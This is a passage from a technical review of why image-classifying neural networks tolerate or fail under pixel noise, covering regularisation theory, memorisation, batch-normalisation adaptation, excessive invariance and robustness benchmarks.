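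Real training takes many steps and changes several layers. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) analyses one step of feature learning in networks with several linear layers. There too, the step is guaranteed to lower the error on new data, compared with skipping it, only if a signal-to-noise condition holds.

Later training steps still favour a low noise gain because the loss curve bends upwards. Suppose y w · x is 2 for some picture, which gives a loss of 0.13. If noise moves it to 0 or 4 with equal probability, the loss becomes 0.69 or 0.02, which averages 0.36, nearly three times the loss without noise. So if two weight vectors respond equally to μ, the one with the lower noise gain has the lower expected loss on new noisy pictures.

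### Training noise as a penalty

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out this effect for networks in general, when someone adds a fresh draw of weak noise to every training picture each time it is used. Let f(x) be the network's output, t its target, and ½(f(x) − t)² the loss. For small noise, the output changes by approximately

$$f(x+N)-f(x) \approx \sum_i N_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \frac12\sum_{i,j}N_iN_j\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\partial x_j}.$$

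Each noise value averages zero, its square averages σ², and the product of two different ones averages zero. Substituting this into the loss and averaging over the noise gives

$$\frac12\left(f-t\right)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2+(f-t)\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}\right].$$

The second-derivative term is awkward because it can be negative. (Bishop's paper prints it with an extra factor of ½, which makes no difference to the result.) But it vanishes where it matters. Without added noise, the best output for a picture x is the average of all targets that go with x, and weak noise shifts that best output by an amount of order σ². At the minimum, f − t therefore averages out to order σ², and multiplying by the σ² in front makes the term negligible. That leaves a penalty of

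$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2,$$

which is large if small changes to the picture move the output a lot. Training with weak noise is thus equivalent to training on clean pictures with a penalty on the output's sensitivity to its input. The argument assumes plenty of data and a network flexible enough to reach the best output.

For linear regression, f(x) = w · x, and the result is exact at any noise level:

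$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac12\left(w\cdot(x+N)-t\right)^2\right]=\tfrac12\left(w\cdot x-t\right)^2+\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

The penalty is half the variance of the output noise. It has the same form as weight decay, a standard loss term that keeps weights small by penalising their squares.

For the loss that classifiers use, Bishop's penalty becomes ½σ²p(1 − p)‖∇a‖², where a is the score and p is the probability computed from it. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the classifier gives both labels equal probability and about 0.03 when it gives one label a probability of 0.97. The penalty therefore falls mainly on pictures near the decision boundary, where noise is most likely to change the label.

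Ordinary photographs already contain some noise, so ordinary training includes this penalty, though probably in a very weak form. The penalty is proportional to the variance of the noise, and the camera noise that Ramesh and colleagues measured had about 1/460 of the variance of noise at σ = 0.1. This may partly explain why VGG-19 performed poorly on heavy noise until Jang and colleagues trained it on noisy pictures.

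Also, unlike Bishop's noise, a photograph's natural grain stays the same each time the network trains on it, so the network can learn to recognise the grain of particular pictures.

### Learning the pattern or memorising the noise

Large networks can memorise noise very well. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that networks learned the assigned label for every CIFAR-10 training picture even when researchers replaced all the labels with random ones and kept the training settings the same. The networks could also do this when the researchers replaced the photographs with Gaussian noise, and the loss started falling sooner than it did for real photographs with random labels. Two noise images are almost perpendicular in a space of 3,072 dimensions, which probably makes them easier to tell apart than two photographs of frogs.

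Only the random pixel values could identify the label in the noise images, so the networks learned to use them. Learning these labels did not help the networks classify new pictures. What determines whether a network trained on real labels learns the useful pattern or the noise?

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, answered this question for a simplified network. Each of their pictures has two patches. One contains yμ, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and μ is a fixed vector, and the other contains noise independent of the label and perpendicular to μ. The network applies m filters for each label to both patches, passes each response z through max(0, z)^q with q greater than 2, and averages the results. The final score is the average for label +1 minus the average for label −1.

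Every gradient is a combination of μ and the noise patterns in the training pictures, so a filter for label +1 always has the form

$$w = w_0+\gamma\frac{\mu}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_i\frac{N_i}{\lVert N_i\rVert^2},$$

where w₀ is its random starting value. The number γ records how much of the pattern the filter has learned, and ρᵢ how far it has memorised (or learned to oppose) the noise in picture i. All n pictures contribute to γ, but only picture i contributes to ρᵢ. On the other hand, the noise patch is usually much longer than μ and produces larger responses. With q above 2, responses that start larger also grow disproportionately faster.

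This sets up a race. While the loss is still high, the time needed to learn the pattern is proportional to 1/‖μ‖^q, and the time needed to memorise the noise is proportional to n/(σ√d)^q. The pattern wins if

$$n\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sigma\sqrt d}\right)^q$$

is large enough, and the noise wins if it is small enough. Cao and colleagues prove that the training loss can fall as close to zero as one likes in both cases. The loss on new pictures also becomes tiny if the pattern wins, but stays at a constant level if the noise wins. A low training loss is therefore no evidence that a network has learned to disregard noise.

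In the toy problem, ‖μ‖/(σ√d) is 4/100 = 0.04. For q = 3, the expression reaches 1 at 15,625 pictures, whereas the two parts of the linear classifier's weights were equally long at only 625. When the filter learns the pattern rather than the noise, its response to the pattern grows far beyond the scale of the initial responses, while the noise coefficients stay near that scale. Gradient descent therefore reduces the filter's response to noise relative to its response to the pattern, but not in absolute terms.

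However, the theorem's conditions are far from practice. For q = 3, ignoring constants and logarithms, d must be at least m⁴n⁴. Ten training pictures and one filter per label would already require 10,000 dimensions, while ImageNet has 1.28 million photographs in 150,528 dimensions. Noise in real photographs also covers the cat, not just the background.

Clean images that vary in only a few directions have a low rank, and adding background noise raises that rank sharply. In *Gradient Descent Robustly Learns the Intrinsic Dimension of Data*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that the noise affected the rank of a trained convolutional network far less. For one simplified model of the data, they proved that gradient descent can recover the dimension of the clean images even with relatively strong background noise. Their experiments on real data sets give the result some support beyond that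 model.

A network can sometimes recover from memorising noise. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) studies training in which some labels are deliberately made wrong at random, on data whose pattern is weak compared with the noise. At first, both the learned pattern and the memorised noise grow exponentially, and the noise comes to dominate the output. The label errors then keep the memorised noise oscillating within a fixed range, while the learned pattern continues to grow until it dominates instead. This is probably because a wrong label on a memorised picture produces a high loss, which weakens the network's memory of that picture's noise, while the correctly labelled majority still reinforces the pattern.

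### Limited information in the weights

To memorise random labels for the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, a network must store about 50,000 × log₂ 10 ≈ 166,000 bits in its weights, and twice as many photographs would require twice as many bits. A real pattern takes a limited number of bits, however many photographs show it. Achille and Soatto (2017) argue in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* that limiting the information in the weights therefore leads a network to disregard noise.

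Their argument starts with the activations. Let X be the input, Y its label, N a nuisance such as noise, and T a representation that keeps all the information about the label. Then

$$I(T;N)\le I(T;X)-I(X;Y).$$

Because the noise and the label are independent, information in T about one can't also count as information about the other. If T contains 15 bits about the input and 10 of them are needed for the label, at most 5 can be about the noise. Achille and Soatto also show that, for some nuisance, the amount of information in T comes close to this limit. Therefore, among representations that keep all the information about the label, those with the least information about the input are the least sensitive to nuisances.

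They then connect the activations to the weights. In their model, each weight is a learned value multiplied by a random factor with mean 1, and α sets the strength of the randomness. For one linear layer, under certain assumptions, the information per unit about the input, plus a measure of the overlap between units, is within a small constant of

$$g(\alpha)=-\tfrac12\log\left(1-e^{-\alpha}\right).$$

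Weights that hold less information about the training set can tolerate more randomness, so they pass on less about each picture, including its noise. Weights that vary randomly by 10% pass on about 3.3 bits per unit, while weights that vary by 131% pass on 0.33 bits.

Achille and Soatto tested the first half of this account by adding to the loss a penalty on the information in the weights. As they strengthened the penalty, a network trained on random CIFAR-10 labels switched abruptly from fitting the labels to being unable to fit them, close to the penalty strength the theory predicted. With real labels, the information needed to fit the data without overfitting levelled off as they added photographs to the training set.

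Ordinary training has no such penalty, but Achille and Soatto argue that gradient descent on small random batches supplies one implicitly. Under certain conditions, it favours flat minima, which are settings of the weights where small changes hardly raise the loss. Such weights need less precision and so hold less information. The explanation depends on those conditions, however, and networks trained in the ordinary way did memorise random labels.

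The step from weights to activations is also open to objection. A trained network's weights are usually fixed numbers, and without internal randomness the information I(T;X) no longer measures how strongly a layer responds to noise. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* (2021) raises this problem for compression accounts generally, and finds no clear causal link between compression and accuracy on new data. The bound for one layer also assumes that input values are uncorrelated, but neighbouring pixels are correlated. Finally, the invertible i-RevNet shows that a network can reach high accuracy without its convolutional layers discarding information.

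Experiments have given mixed results on whether compression goes with good performance on new data. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* describes a linear network that Saxe and colleagues found performed well on new data without compression. They chose Gaussian inputs, which allow both quantities to be calculated exactly, as *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* explains. But Chelombiev and colleagues found that networks whose last layer compressed more also tended to be more accurate on new data.

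Randomness in training doesn't by itself prevent memorisation either. Private training limits what the weights can reveal about any one example, usually by adding noise to the gradients. *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective* (2025) splits the weights into pattern and memorised noise, much as Cao and colleagues do. It proves that a privately trained network can still learn mainly the noise, reach a low training loss and do badly on new pictures. Achille and Soatto give a good reason to expect invariance if something limits the information in a network, but it is much less certain that ordinary training limits it enough.

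### Weights that training never changes

Noise can reduce accuracy during training only if the training pictures contain it. Suppose the training pictures don't vary in some direction of pixel space. Each gradient of a linear classifier is a weighted sum of the training pictures, so it has no component in that direction, and the weight there keeps its random starting value. The classifier works normally on clean test pictures because they don't vary in that direction either. White noise does vary in that direction, so the leftover weight lets it change the score.

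Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, call the set of such directions the frozen subspace. If λ is the variance of the training pictures along a direction, the gap between the weight's starting value and its final value shrinks in proportion to

$$e^{-\lambda t/\tau},$$

where t is the training time and τ depends on the learning rate. At λ = 0 the weight never moves.

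In the toy problem, suppose the training pictures are free of white noise and vary in only 625 of the 10,000 directions, and training finds the ideal weights within those 625. If we scale the weights so that the response to μ is 1, the learned part has length 0.25. The other 9,375 weights keep their starting values, which have a standard deviation of 0.01 and a combined length of 0.97. When noise with σ = 1 is added to the test pictures, the signal-to-noise ratio is only 1.0 instead of 4, and accuracy is 84%. Starting values ten times smaller would give a ratio of 3.7.

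Training on photographs probably leaves few directions in which a filter's weights never change, because a first-layer filter in ResNet-50 covers only 147 values and is trained on an enormous number of different patches. But the power of photographs falls roughly as 1/f², where f is spatial frequency, so a ripple ten times as fine has about a hundredth of the variance and takes a hundred times as long to learn. Weights for the finest detail may still be close to their starting values when training stops, and white noise is as strong at that scale as at any other.

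Weight decay removes these leftovers because it shrinks every weight a little at each step, even when the pictures provide no gradient. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay coefficient of 0.0001, both common choices, a frozen weight halves about every 69,000 steps and falls to a tenth of its size after about 230,000. *Minnorm training* (2018) reports that in linear networks trained on too few examples, the error on new data rose with the size of the initial weights. Decaying the frozen weights during training removed this dependence, and the network eventually performed as well as one whose frozen weights the researchers had deleted by hand.

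Networks with rectifiers have a similar weakness. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, 2023) shows that after ordinary training on data confined to a flat subspace, the output remains so sensitive to changes perpendicular to the subspace that a small one can alter the label. Smaller initial weights or a penalty on squared weights reduced this sensitivity.

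Adding white noise to the training pictures also solves the problem of frozen weights, because it gives every direction a variance of at least σ². The noise is independent of the label, so the best value for a weight that responds only to noise is zero. This is the effect of Bishop's penalty, considered separately for each direction.

The penalty acts on the network's output, however, and leaves the hidden layers largely unconstrained. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) examines linear networks with a hidden layer, where many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well. Noise in the input favours solutions that don't respond to unused directions, but the hidden activations of these solutions need not be specific to the task. Only noise in the weights favours task-specific hidden activations. A network's output can therefore be as insensitive to input noise as possible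 without an early layer that filters the noise out.

Two other theories from 2026 also give an important role to penalties on the weights. In *Task-Driven Kernel Flows*, wide networks trained with a squared-weight penalty come to suppress random fluctuations except in directions relevant to the task, but they can no longer learn every possible function. *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics* studies a network that feeds its activations back into itself and has to learn a simple filter. Too much noise drives the strength of the learned filter to zero only if a penalty limits the sizes of the weights. The filter then stops responding to the signal as well as the noise. In that theory, noise changes the learned solutions but doesn't necessarily improve them.

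### Noise that predicts the label

The most direct way to test whether noise filtering is instrumental is to train a network on images with a noise-like pattern that reveals the label. The network should use the pattern if filtering is instrumental, and ignore it if training has a built-in tendency to discard anything that looks like noise.

Malhotra and Bowers (2019) did this in *The contrasting roles of shape in human vision and convolutional neural networks*, using CIFAR-10 photographs enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels. They drew one random noise mask for each of the ten classes and added it to every training picture in that class. In one version, the mask shifted each grey value by a random amount of up to 4 levels out of 255. The standard deviation of these shifts was about 0.009 on the black-to-white scale, one eleventh of that of the noise in the running example. In another version, the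 mask turned 5% of the pixels black or white, and in a third it changed a single pixel out of 50,176.

A VGG-16 and a ResNet-101, both already trained on ImageNet, labelled test pictures almost perfectly when each picture had the mask of its own class. Accuracy fell to zero when the researchers swapped the masks between classes, and to the level of guessing when they removed the masks. Several standard methods of preventing overfitting, including weight decay and dropout, made no difference.

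A linear classifier would also use such a mask. Suppose we add yν to every picture in the toy problem, where ν is a fixed random pattern of length 8, perpendicular to μ. With unlimited training pictures, one gradient step gives weights proportional to μ + ν, and the mask contributes four times as much to the score as the original pattern.

| Test pictures | One-step linear classifier, two labels | Trained networks, ten labels |
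|---|---|---|
| Mask of the right class | about 100% | nearly 100% |
| Mask of another class | about 0% | 0% |
| No mask | 96% | about 10% |

In the last row, the linear classifier still responds to μ and does well without the mask, but the networks retained no usable information about the objects. One probable cause is that the loss barely rewards learning a second cue once the first one works. The slope of the loss falls from 0.5 at y w · x = 0 to 0.007 at 5, so a picture already classified confidently from the mask has hardly any further influence on the weights.

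Even training on clean pictures first didn't stop networks from relying on a single pixel. Malhotra and Bowers trained a VGG-16 on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, then continued with photographs that each had one pixel indicating the class. The network came to depend entirely on that pixel, and its accuracy dropped close to chance on photographs without it. When only three of the ten classes had such a pixel, the network labelled the other seven with nearly 90% accuracy, presumably from the objects themselves, but still relied on the pixel for those three.

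A fixed mask is not much like noise, since a filter can match it. Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, therefore drew a new mask for every picture and let the class determine only the mask's statistics. In the salt-and-pepper version, randomly chosen pixels turned black or white, and the share of pixels changed ranged from 3% to 6% depending on the class. The networks again labelled pictures almost perfectly with their own class's noise, but did no better than chance with another class's noise and little better than chance with no noise.

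To use this cue, a network must in effect count altered pixels. If the ten densities were evenly spaced, neighbouring classes would differ by about 167 pixels, and chance would make the count vary with a standard deviation of 38 to 53 pixels. So the network must count over most of the picture to separate the classes reliably. Pooling over a large area can suppress white noise in ordinary pictures, but here it measures how much noise there is.

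The other versions are less clear tests. In the additive version, average brightness shifted by up to 50 grey levels depending on the class, so the network could use brightness and ignore the grain. Oddly, accuracy was lower without a mask than with the wrong one. In the single-pixel version, the pixel's position and colour varied around an average for each class. When the pixel was missing, ResNet-101 kept somewhat more of its accuracy than VGG-16.

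The researchers replaced the network's first layer with Gabor filters that training could not alter. The network then relied far less on the noise and single-pixel masks, though its overall performance was lower. Networks with trainable first layers often develop Gabor filters too, but they evidently keep or develop other filters that let the mask through when it is useful.

These experiments support the instrumental account, because the same kind of training that can suppress irrelevant noise made networks depend on informative noise. They don't show how much of an ordinary classifier's tolerance comes from learned filtering, since nobody measured how the noise gain of each layer changed. The masks were also artificial, although a weaker link between noise and label may be common in real data. *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2025) cites evidence that the noise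 in real data sets differs between classes. In its model, which is similar to that of Cao and colleagues, the noise is a random pattern ζ multiplied by a matrix that depends on the label. If ζ averages zero, averaging the pictures of a class cancels this noise, but a network with rectifiers can still detect that the noise is stronger in some directions for one class than for another.

Noise can be useful even when it reveals nothing about the label by itself. *Learning to Utilize Correlated Auxiliary Noise* (2020) describes experiments on handwritten digits with a black border. The researchers added noise to the digits and, in one training set, correlated noise to the border. The border noise doesn't indicate which digit is inside, but a network can use it to estimate the noise on the digit and subtract it. A convolutional network trained with the noisy border classified noisy digits better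 than one of the same design trained with a clean border, so it had learned to use the border noise to cancel part of the noise on the digit.

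## Where the invariance fails

Averaging filters, thresholds and high dimension protect a classifier from noise only within limits. Strong noise exceeds the thresholds, and patterned noise can survive the averaging. Noise also changes the typical size of the activations, so settings fixed during training no longer suit them. A classifier can also be too invariant and ignore a change that alters the correct label.

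### Strong noise

The 7 by 7 edge filter with a bias of −0.1 responds in only 0.06% of flat patches at σ = 0.1. At σ = 0.38, the highest level in ImageNet-C, the noise in its response has a standard deviation of 0.117, which exceeds the threshold of 0.1, and the filter responds in about 20% of flat patches. Ignoring clipping, a completely flat image would then produce about 9,400 false edges instead of 28. Increasing the noise less than fourfold therefore produces over 300 times as many false edges, which is one reason accuracy can fall steeply over a fairly narrow range of σ.

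Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared people with three ImageNet networks (GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152) on twelve kinds of distortion. The observers, five or six for most distortions, saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. Across 82,880 trials, people and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People did better on every other distortion, and by a wide margin on uniform noise, which adds a random number from a fixed range to every pixel. The noise test was severe because the researchers first reduced the picture's contrast to 30%, making the same noise over three times as strong relative to the picture.

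The networks' errors were also concentrated in a few categories. In strong uniform noise, ResNet-152 classified almost every image as "bottle", while people still spread their answers over all the categories. Jang and colleagues later found a similar concentration in white noise.

ImageNet-C made such comparisons routine. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* scores a network f on each kind of damage c by adding up its error rates E over the five severities s and dividing by AlexNet's total:

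$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is a classifier's error relative to AlexNet's, averaged over all 15 kinds of corruption, so AlexNet's mCE is 100% by definition. ResNet-50 mislabelled 23.9% of clean photographs and AlexNet mislabelled 43.5%, so ResNet-50 made 45% fewer errors. Under Gaussian noise it made only 20% fewer, so more than half of the improvement did not carry over.

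### Current models

Newer models do much better. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents a large vision model trained without labels, reports the best ImageNet-C robustness in its own comparison, though that score covers all kinds of damage, not just noise. *LAION-C* (2025) tested current models on new synthetic distortions, such as mosaics and vertical lines, that were probably absent from their training data. The best models matched or slightly beat people, whereas in 2018 people had been far ahead. These distortions aren't white noise, but the result suggests that the old gap between people and networks may no longer hold.

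*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) reports that Gaussian noise lowered CLIP's accuracy by 5.4 points to 86.6% and DINOv2's by 4.4 points to 89.7%. These figures appear to be for classifying photographs of food, an easier task than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 labels. *SwordBench* found that at severity 4, a strong setting, Gaussian noise and shot noise (the random variation in how many photons reach a sensor) were the only kinds of damage that consistently lowered accuracy across models. Its tests left out severity 5 (σ = 0.38) because it changed the pictures too drastically.

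Multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures, lose accuracy gradually. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) added noise to the pictures in MMMU-Pro, a set of 1,730 exam-style questions, and gave them to the language model GLM-5.3 with a vision component attached. It answered 63.2% correctly at σ = 0.1, and about 62.9% with clean pictures. A second test with stronger noise apparently used only 180 questions:

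| Noise level (σ) | Correct answers | Change from clean pictures (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 61.1% | 0.0 (−5.0 to 5.0) |
| 0.25 | 55.6% | −5.6 (−10.6 to −0.6) |
| 0.50 | 51.7% | −9.4 (−15.6 to −3.3) |
| 1.00 | 41.7% | −19.4 (−26.1 to −12.8) |

If σ is on the black-to-white scale, hardly anything is visible in the pictures behind the last row. Some of the 41.7% probably comes from questions that the model can answer, or guess, from the text alone, so question answering probably overstates how well the model tolerates noise. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) found a similarly mild effect in LLaVA, a smaller multimodal model that uses CLIP to process pictures. Its score on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, fell from 61.9 to 57.4 under noise at severity 5.

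### Patterned noise

White noise spreads its power evenly over all wave patterns, so any one filter receives little of it. But noise concentrated in a single wave pattern can match a filter exactly.

Suppose we add vertical stripes to a flat patch instead of white noise, with the same standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel value. The edge filter responds most strongly when one dark and one light stripe together span about nine pixels. At that width, the response has a standard deviation of 0.167, over five times the 0.031 that white noise causes. It exceeds the filter's threshold at 36% of positions, compared with 0.06% for white noise. Averaging along the edge greatly reduces white noise but doesn't reduce the stripes, because they are constant in that direction.

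Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, mapped this sensitivity for whole networks. For each spatial frequency, they take a wave pattern U of length 1, multiply it by a chosen length v and a random sign r, and add it to every test photograph:

$$\tilde X_{i,j}=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j}.$$

The indices i and j give the number of waves across and down the picture. Each cell's colour in the Fourier heat map shows the network's error rate on photographs altered with that cell's wave pattern. The broadest waves are at the centre of the map, and finer ones are towards the edges.

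The map of an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 showed low error only in a small area at the centre, meaning that the network was highly sensitive to all but the broadest waves. At v = 24, some waves reduced its accuracy on ImageNet to less than 10%, although people could still recognise the pictures. At v = 15.7, some waves still reduced accuracy to below 30%. Yin and colleagues altered each colour channel separately, so if v is the length in one channel, the total length at v = 24 is 41.6. White noise at σ = 0.1 has a similar length, 38.8, but leaves most of ResNet-50's correct labels unchanged.

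### When training on one kind of noise helps with another

Yin and colleagues also trained networks on noisy photographs, drawing a new σ between 0 and 0.4 for each batch. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet for each kind of damage, averaged over five severities. One version of the network had a fixed filter in front that kept only the low frequencies. Another used AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image alterations.

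| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise in training | Low-frequency filter in front | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2% | 74.3% | 70.8% | 77.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 69.6% | 49.0% | 58.0% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 47.4% | 40.3% | 65.3% |
| Reduced contrast | 44.5% | 35.8% | 34.7% | 56.6% |

Training with noise raised accuracy under noise by almost 25 points but lowered it in fog by almost 10. The heat maps show that the noise-trained network had become much less sensitive to fine waves and slightly more sensitive to the broadest ones, which may explain both changes. White noise mainly damages fine detail, so a network trained on it learns to rely on broad patterns. Fog and low contrast mainly disturb those broad patterns.

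Frequency doesn't explain everything, however. The researchers made "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. Training a CIFAR-10 network on this noise lowered its accuracy in the thickest fog from 74.3% to 46.3%. Fog covers a picture in coherent clouds, and training on the same frequencies in random positions evidently doesn't teach a network to handle them.

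Even two kinds of noise that look alike can require different filtering. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks from scratch on one distortion at a time, and each network far outperformed people on the distortion it was trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise was close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa. Networks trained on every distortion except one of these two classified only 11–14% of images correctly on the one left out. Guessing would give 6.25%, and a network trained on the missing kind got over 70%.

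One likely reason is that salt-and-pepper noise leaves many pixels untouched. If it turns 20% of them black or white, the other 80% are unchanged, and a network can learn to ignore extreme values and use the rest. Under uniform noise nearly every pixel is slightly wrong, so the network has to average pixels instead. Averaging works poorly on salt-and-pepper noise because it includes the black and white pixels.

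Other experiments found much better transfer. Yin and colleagues raised ResNet-50's accuracy under impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, from 42.1% to 67.9% by training it on Gaussian noise. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) found that transfer between kinds of damage was generally limited, but that Gaussian and impulse noise were the most compatible. Rusak and colleagues found that carefully tuned training with Gaussian noise, or with speckle noise, which is stronger in brighter areas, worked surprisingly well against kinds of damage that were not in the training data. The low contrast in Geirhos and colleagues' tests may explain some of the disagreement. Their training also differed, because networks trained on a single distortion were not also trained on clean, full-contrast pictures. Transfer between kinds of noise is therefore possible,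 but it depends on the strength of the noise and the rest of the training.

### Stored averages that no longer fit

Many convolutional networks use batch normalisation. During training, this step subtracts each filter's mean response over the current batch of pictures and divides by the standard deviation, so that the filter's responses have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After training, the network instead uses stored averages of the training means and standard deviations, which are wrong for noisy pictures.

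In the pixel example from the section on early layers, the difference between two neighbouring pixels had a standard deviation of 0.11 in clean photographs, and noise at σ = 0.1 added 0.14. Because the two are independent, their variances add, giving a total standard deviation of 0.18. Normalisation still divides by the stored 0.11, so the normalised responses have a standard deviation of 1.6 instead of 1. For the average of a 3 by 3 block, the same noise raises the standard deviation by only 1%. The next layer therefore receives the fine-detail responses, which are mostly noise, at 1.6 times their usual strength, and the cleaner averages at nearly their usual strength.

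If we measure the standard deviation again on noisy pictures and divide by the new value, 0.18, the fine-detail responses return to their usual strength. This weakens the useful part of those responses along with the noise, but it restores the relative filter strengths that the later weights were trained on.

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, tested this remedy, which needs no labels and no retraining. They combined the stored mean m and variance v with values measured on n new pictures:

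$$\bar m=\frac{N\,m_{\text{stored}}+n\,m_{\text{new}}}{N+n},\qquad \bar v=\frac{N\,v_{\text{stored}}+n\,v_{\text{new}}}{N+n}.$$

N is the number of pictures the stored values count for. With N = 16 and a single new picture, the new measurement has a weight of only 1/17, but it still reduced ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 71.4%. Computing new values from the whole test set lowered mCE to 62.2% and raised average accuracy over all the damaged pictures from 39.2% to 50.7%. Using 16 to 32 pictures gave almost the full benefit. All 25 networks tested from a standard software library improved, typically by about 10 points of mCE.

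*Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) independently reported a significant improvement from the same technique. The gain shows that classifiers fail on damaged pictures partly because later layers receive the network's features at the wrong strength, even though those features are still present.

Batch normalisation is not itself the cause. Versions of ResNet-50 that Schneider and colleagues trained without it had a mean corruption error (mCE) of about 72%, a little better than the standard version and much worse than the corrected one. Noise presumably disturbs their activations too, but they have no stored averages, so there is no simple setting to correct.

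The method works only if the pictures in a batch share the same damage. When Schneider and colleagues mixed all kinds and severities of damage, the error rate fell only from 61.1% to 60.9%. The method also didn't help networks first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, and it made the largest one slightly worse. Such training may already cover much of the shift.

*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) tested TENT, which replaces the network's stored averages with those of the current batch and also adjusts the scaling of each filter to make the network's answers more confident. On CIFAR-10 pictures with 15 kinds of damage, TENT raised accuracy from 86.9% to 90.9% at the lowest severity and from 56.5% to 81.4% at the highest. But according to the survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), small batches give unreliable statistics,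 and correcting these may not be enough when conditions keep changing. The survey also calls for methods that don't depend on the type of model. Vision transformers usually normalise each picture using that picture's own values, so they have no stored averages to replace.

### Ignoring too much

Whether ignoring a change is good depends on the task. If one dark dot is added to a photograph of a white tile and the task is to name the object, the answer is still "tile", so a network that averages the dot away loses nothing. If the task is to find faulty tiles in a factory, the same dot decides the label because it is the only evidence of a fault.

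A network can also ignore information that its own training task requires. Suppose a classifier must tell which of two spheres a point lies on, where both spheres are centered on the origin in 100 dimensions and have radii 1 and 10. A classifier that measures only the length of the first 50 coordinates gets about 0.7 for random points on the inner sphere and 7 for random points on the outer one, so it makes practically no mistakes on them. But scaling up the other 50 coordinates of an inner-sphere point until its total length is 10 moves it to the outer sphere, and the classifier still answers "inner" because the first 50 coordinates haven't changed.

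Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found this failure in a trained network on those same two spheres, despite its perfect accuracy in ordinary testing. They then looked for it in ImageNet classifiers, using an invertible network related to i-RevNet. The network's last layer has as many numbers as the picture. The first 1,000 are the label scores, written z_s, and the rest, z_n, have no effect on the label. Because the network F can run backwards, the researchers could take the scores from one photograph and the remaining numbers from another, and compute a picture that has both:

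$$x_{\text{new}}=F^{-1}\left(z_s^{\text{first}},\,z_n^{\text{second}}\right).$$

One network gave exactly the same 1,000 scores to a photograph and to a constructed picture that looked like a different photograph. The network's error rate was 29.5%, close to VGG-19's 28.7%. A gradient search produced a similar result for ResNet-152, although the scores matched only approximately. So a classifier's label, and even all its probabilities, can stay the same while the object in the picture changes completely. White noise would practically never produce such a picture, so someone has to construct it deliberately.

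Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss, which does not push the network to use the remaining evidence once its scores predict the training labels well. To fix this, they add a second classifier trained to predict the label from the unused numbers, z_n, and penalise the main network when the second classifier succeeds. This pushes evidence about the label out of z_n.

Training a network to tolerate more changes can also make it ignore changes that should alter its label. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that classifiers trained to withstand every change up to a fixed size were more vulnerable to such changes than undefended ones. This training requires the same label everywhere within a given distance of each picture, which is wrong for any picture where a smaller change can turn one object into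 another.

### Training on noisy pictures

The most direct remedy for noise is noise augmentation, which adds random noise to the training pictures. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, it lowered accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs by two points, and also lowered accuracy in fog and low contrast. Sutton and colleagues found that systems robust to large random changes can still be vulnerable to small adversarial changes that are easy to construct.

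Accuracy on clean pictures suffers because noise training discourages the use of fine detail, some of which helps to identify objects. The harm depends on the amount of noise. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with noise of σ = 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 added to varying shares of the pictures. Adding noise to just 5% of the training pictures substantially reduced the loss on noisy test pictures. The two lower noise levels gave the best balance, while σ = 0.5 began to harm performance on clean pictures, especially when a large share of the training set was noisy.

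Rusak and colleagues trained the classifier on the uncorrelated noise that harmed it most, instead of on fixed noise. In tests by Schneider and colleagues, this raised ResNet-50's average accuracy over all kinds of damage in ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 50.4%. Correcting the batch-normalisation statistics as well raised it to 58.0%, so the two remedies evidently address partly different problems.

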